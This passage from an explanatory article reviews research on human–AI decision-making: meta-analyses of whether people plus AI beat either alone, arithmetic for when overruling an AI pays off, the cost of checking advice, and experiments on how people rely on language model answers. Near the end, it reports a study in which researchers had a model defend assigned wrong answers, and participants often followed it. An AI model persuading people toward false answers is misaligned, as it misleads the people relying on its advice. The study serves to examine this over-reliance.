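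AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks is statistically significant, but only 34 results concern creation, and they don't establish a gain there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, such as filling in standard passages of a document, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

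The last row is the best evidence for maximal reliance. Where the AI was better alone, participants would have done better on average by copying it.

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments on different tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

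A simpler explanation is that people lose accuracy with good AI because they rely on any AI to the same modest degree, whatever its quality. Suppose a manager with a typical error of 20 units always gives advice a weight of 0.3, and all errors are independent. With advice from a trainee whose typical error is 40 units, the manager's error variance falls from 400 to 340, so the pair does better than either alone. With the algorithm's advice it falls to 205, which is still worse than the algorithm's 100. Yes-or-no decisions can show the same pattern. Suppose an inspector who is right 84% of the time always shifts the cut-off by 0.4 standard deviations towards an aid's answer. With an aid that is right 69% of the time, the inspector reaches 86% and beats both. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, the inspector reaches 91%, which is less accurate than the aid alone.

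The overall loss remained when the researchers removed outliers (−0.25) and when they grouped the results by paper (−0.22). They found no sign of publication bias in this result, but they did find some in the comparison with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high. Sampling error could not explain almost 98% of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The overall loss is also measured against a demanding standard, whichever party did better in each experiment, and a company may not know in advance which that will be.

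*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, automates the analysis and restricts it to generative AI, such as chatbots. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison uses only 171 of the results, about 9%, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the overall pattern more credible.

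People may still be able to improve on an algorithm. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and other arrangements may work better. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Designers can also change the recommendations themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues in which the assisted person did best in 16 of 53 articles. They asked online participants to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions each and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people follow recommendations only when unsure. Participants who used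 it did better than unaided participants and any of the algorithms alone.

### How good an override has to be

Suppose a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right in 90% of their disagreements. The person overrules it whenever they notice a warning sign, such as an odd entry in an applicant's file. Let h be the share of the AI's wrong answers that come with the sign, and f the share of its right answers that do. In 1,000 disagreements, the person corrects 100h decisions and spoils 900f, so overruling helps only if

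100h > 900f, or h/f > 9

The sign must be more than nine times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right in a share q of disagreements, the condition is

h/f > q / (1 − q)

The following table shows 1,000 disagreements with an AI that is right in 900 of them.

| Sign present when the AI is wrong | Sign present when the AI is right | Ratio | Share of overrides that are right | Right decisions |
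|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% | 725 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% | 860 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 50% | 900 |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 74% | 932 |

A person who overrules the AI whenever they see a certain sign loses 40 decisions, even if the sign is five times as common when the AI is wrong. Overruling the AI breaks even when exactly half of the overrides are right. That share is easier to check than the five-to-one ratio, because a person can keep a list of the times they overruled the AI and count how many turned out well.

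The required ratio is 4 if the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, 19 if it is right in 95%, and 99 if it is right in 99%. Someone who overrules the AI because of a sign with a ratio of 5 therefore helps at 80% and does harm at 95%. If the AI improves and the person's habits stay the same, overrides that once helped can start to do harm without anyone noticing.

If leaving a wrong answer in place does K times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the required ratio is divided by K. The AI that was right on 99% of questions was right in 198 of 206 disagreements, so overruling it takes a ratio of about 25 when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the AI's errors do ten times as much harm as the errors the person would introduce, a ratio of about 2.5 is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth involving people who can prevent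 a few very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

### The best policy a person can carry out

Suppose a person's only warning sign has a ratio of 5, and all errors are equally bad. The person knows that the AI is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 disagreements. Someone who recognized all of those errors would make 1,000 right decisions, but this person's warning sign is too weak to justify overruling any recommendation. Their best policy is to accept every one, which makes 900 decisions right. This policy is calibrated reliance because it follows from accurate beliefs about the AI and about how well the person can spot its mistakes.

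From the outside, calibrated reliance can look the same as blind trust until something changes. If the AI gets worse and is right in only 80% of disagreements, a calibrated person starts overruling it when a warning sign appears and gets 820 of every 1,000 decisions right, while a person who trusts it blindly keeps accepting everything and gets 800 right.

The ideal still helps in deciding where to invest. Better training or better information could gain at most 100 decisions, the difference between 900 and 1,000.

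An organization also has to predict how people will use the freedom to overrule the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess use the term "automation benchmark" for the rule that would work best if the algorithm made every decision. An organization should compare this benchmark with the decisions its staff make when they have the final say, as in the calculation that divided X-rays between an AI and radiologists. If the staff fall short, the organization can remove their discretion, limit it to certain types of case, or help them use it better.

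### When checking is worth the time

So far we have assumed that noticing the warning sign takes no time. Now suppose an officer who earns $30 an hour can find out for certain whether the AI is right by spending ten minutes on the file. Each check then costs $5. If a wrong decision costs $50 and the AI is wrong in 10% of disagreements, checking every disagreement saves $5 per check on average, which just covers the officer's time.

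An imperfect check may not be worth doing even when it improves the decisions. A check that catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers has a ratio of 16, well above 9, so it improves the decisions. But it saves only $1.75 per disagreement, so paying $5 for it is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than about $143.

A warning sign that is too weak to justify overruling the AI may still be a good reason to look more closely. The sign with a ratio of 5 appears in 140 of the 1,000 disagreements, and the AI is wrong in 50 of those. Overruling the AI in all 140 would be a mistake. Conclusively checking those 140 files costs $700 and prevents $2,500 of losses, while checking the other 860 would cost more than it saved.

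The time needed to check AI advice depends on the task. Fok and Weld liken verifiable advice to mathematical problems that take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Sometimes only one of the possible answers is quick to check. In their maze example, a blocked path doesn't prove that the maze is unsolvable, because there may be another way through. If people have to redo the whole task to check the AI's advice, it saves them no time.

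People may also check less often than they should. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to an AI, and did worse.

### Experiments with language models

Language models answer in fluent sentences and usually include an explanation, which might help people recognize the models' mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 participants and three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants, who didn't see these probabilities, read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

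Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60 on the area under the curve, the measure Agarwal and colleagues applied to radiologists. Guessing would score 0.50, and the models' hidden confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

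In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In those cases participants judged the models more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they seldom knew a better answer.

Participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. These figures imply that they rejected about 22% of the models' wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.5. The models were right on about half of the questions, so that ratio would have been high enough to improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions. But these questions had four options, and participants who rejected a wrong answer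 found the right one only about 54% of the time, so they needed a ratio of about 1.8 just to match the models' accuracy.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Each participant answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was right on the logic questions. Participants got 36% of those questions right alone and 46% with the advice. Copying every recommendation would have scored about 50%. The researchers calculated a maximum of 62% for someone who always knew whether to rely on the advice, but few people could reach that.

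In the group that saw ordinary advice, participants who disagreed with the model rejected 44% of its wrong recommendations and 34% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.3. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting advice at those rates would be more accurate than always following the model only if the model were right in fewer than 56% of disagreements. With five options, the ratio would have to be higher. Much of the shortfall was therefore discrimination loss, the accuracy lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. If people treated an AI that was right in 90% of yes-or-no disagreements the same way, they would get only 64% of those decisions right, though they might overrule a better AI less often.

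Bo and colleagues also tried three ways of making people more careful. A one-sentence reminder to verify the advice worked best on the logic questions, where people who saw it rejected 56% of wrong advice and 29% of right advice, a ratio of 1.9. That effect was only just significant among many comparisons, and the reminder had no clear benefit for the jars. Highlighting the words with high model uncertainty, or leaving out the model's final answer, made people reject more wrong advice on the logic questions, but seemed to make them reject more right advice too. Across all the groups, participants' confidence on the logic questions rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had chosen correctly.

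People who follow a model's advice closely can still do worse than if they had copied its every answer. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when an assistant called Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Assuming these rates don't depend on Theta's overall accuracy, participants would do better by copying all its answers if it were right on more than 43% of questions.

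Repeated use could teach people how far to rely on a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much participants relied on it.

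When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Someone who initially thought every level of accuracy equally likely should put the model's chance of being right on the fifth question at 5 in 6 after four right answers and 1 in 6 after four wrong ones. Because there were only two options, the sensible response to four wrong answers is to choose the opposite of what the model advises. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but by less than this standard requires, unless they were very sure of their own answers. Their reliance was high at the start and fell when the model made mistakes. They also followed language models more often than human advisors, 83% of the time compared with 65%.

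Participants who never learned the right answers followed the consistently wrong model 48% of the time and the consistently right model 38% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The conversations gave participants little help in telling the two models apart. A model defending a true answer was more persuasive than one defending a false answer only when participants were very confident in their own answers beforehand.
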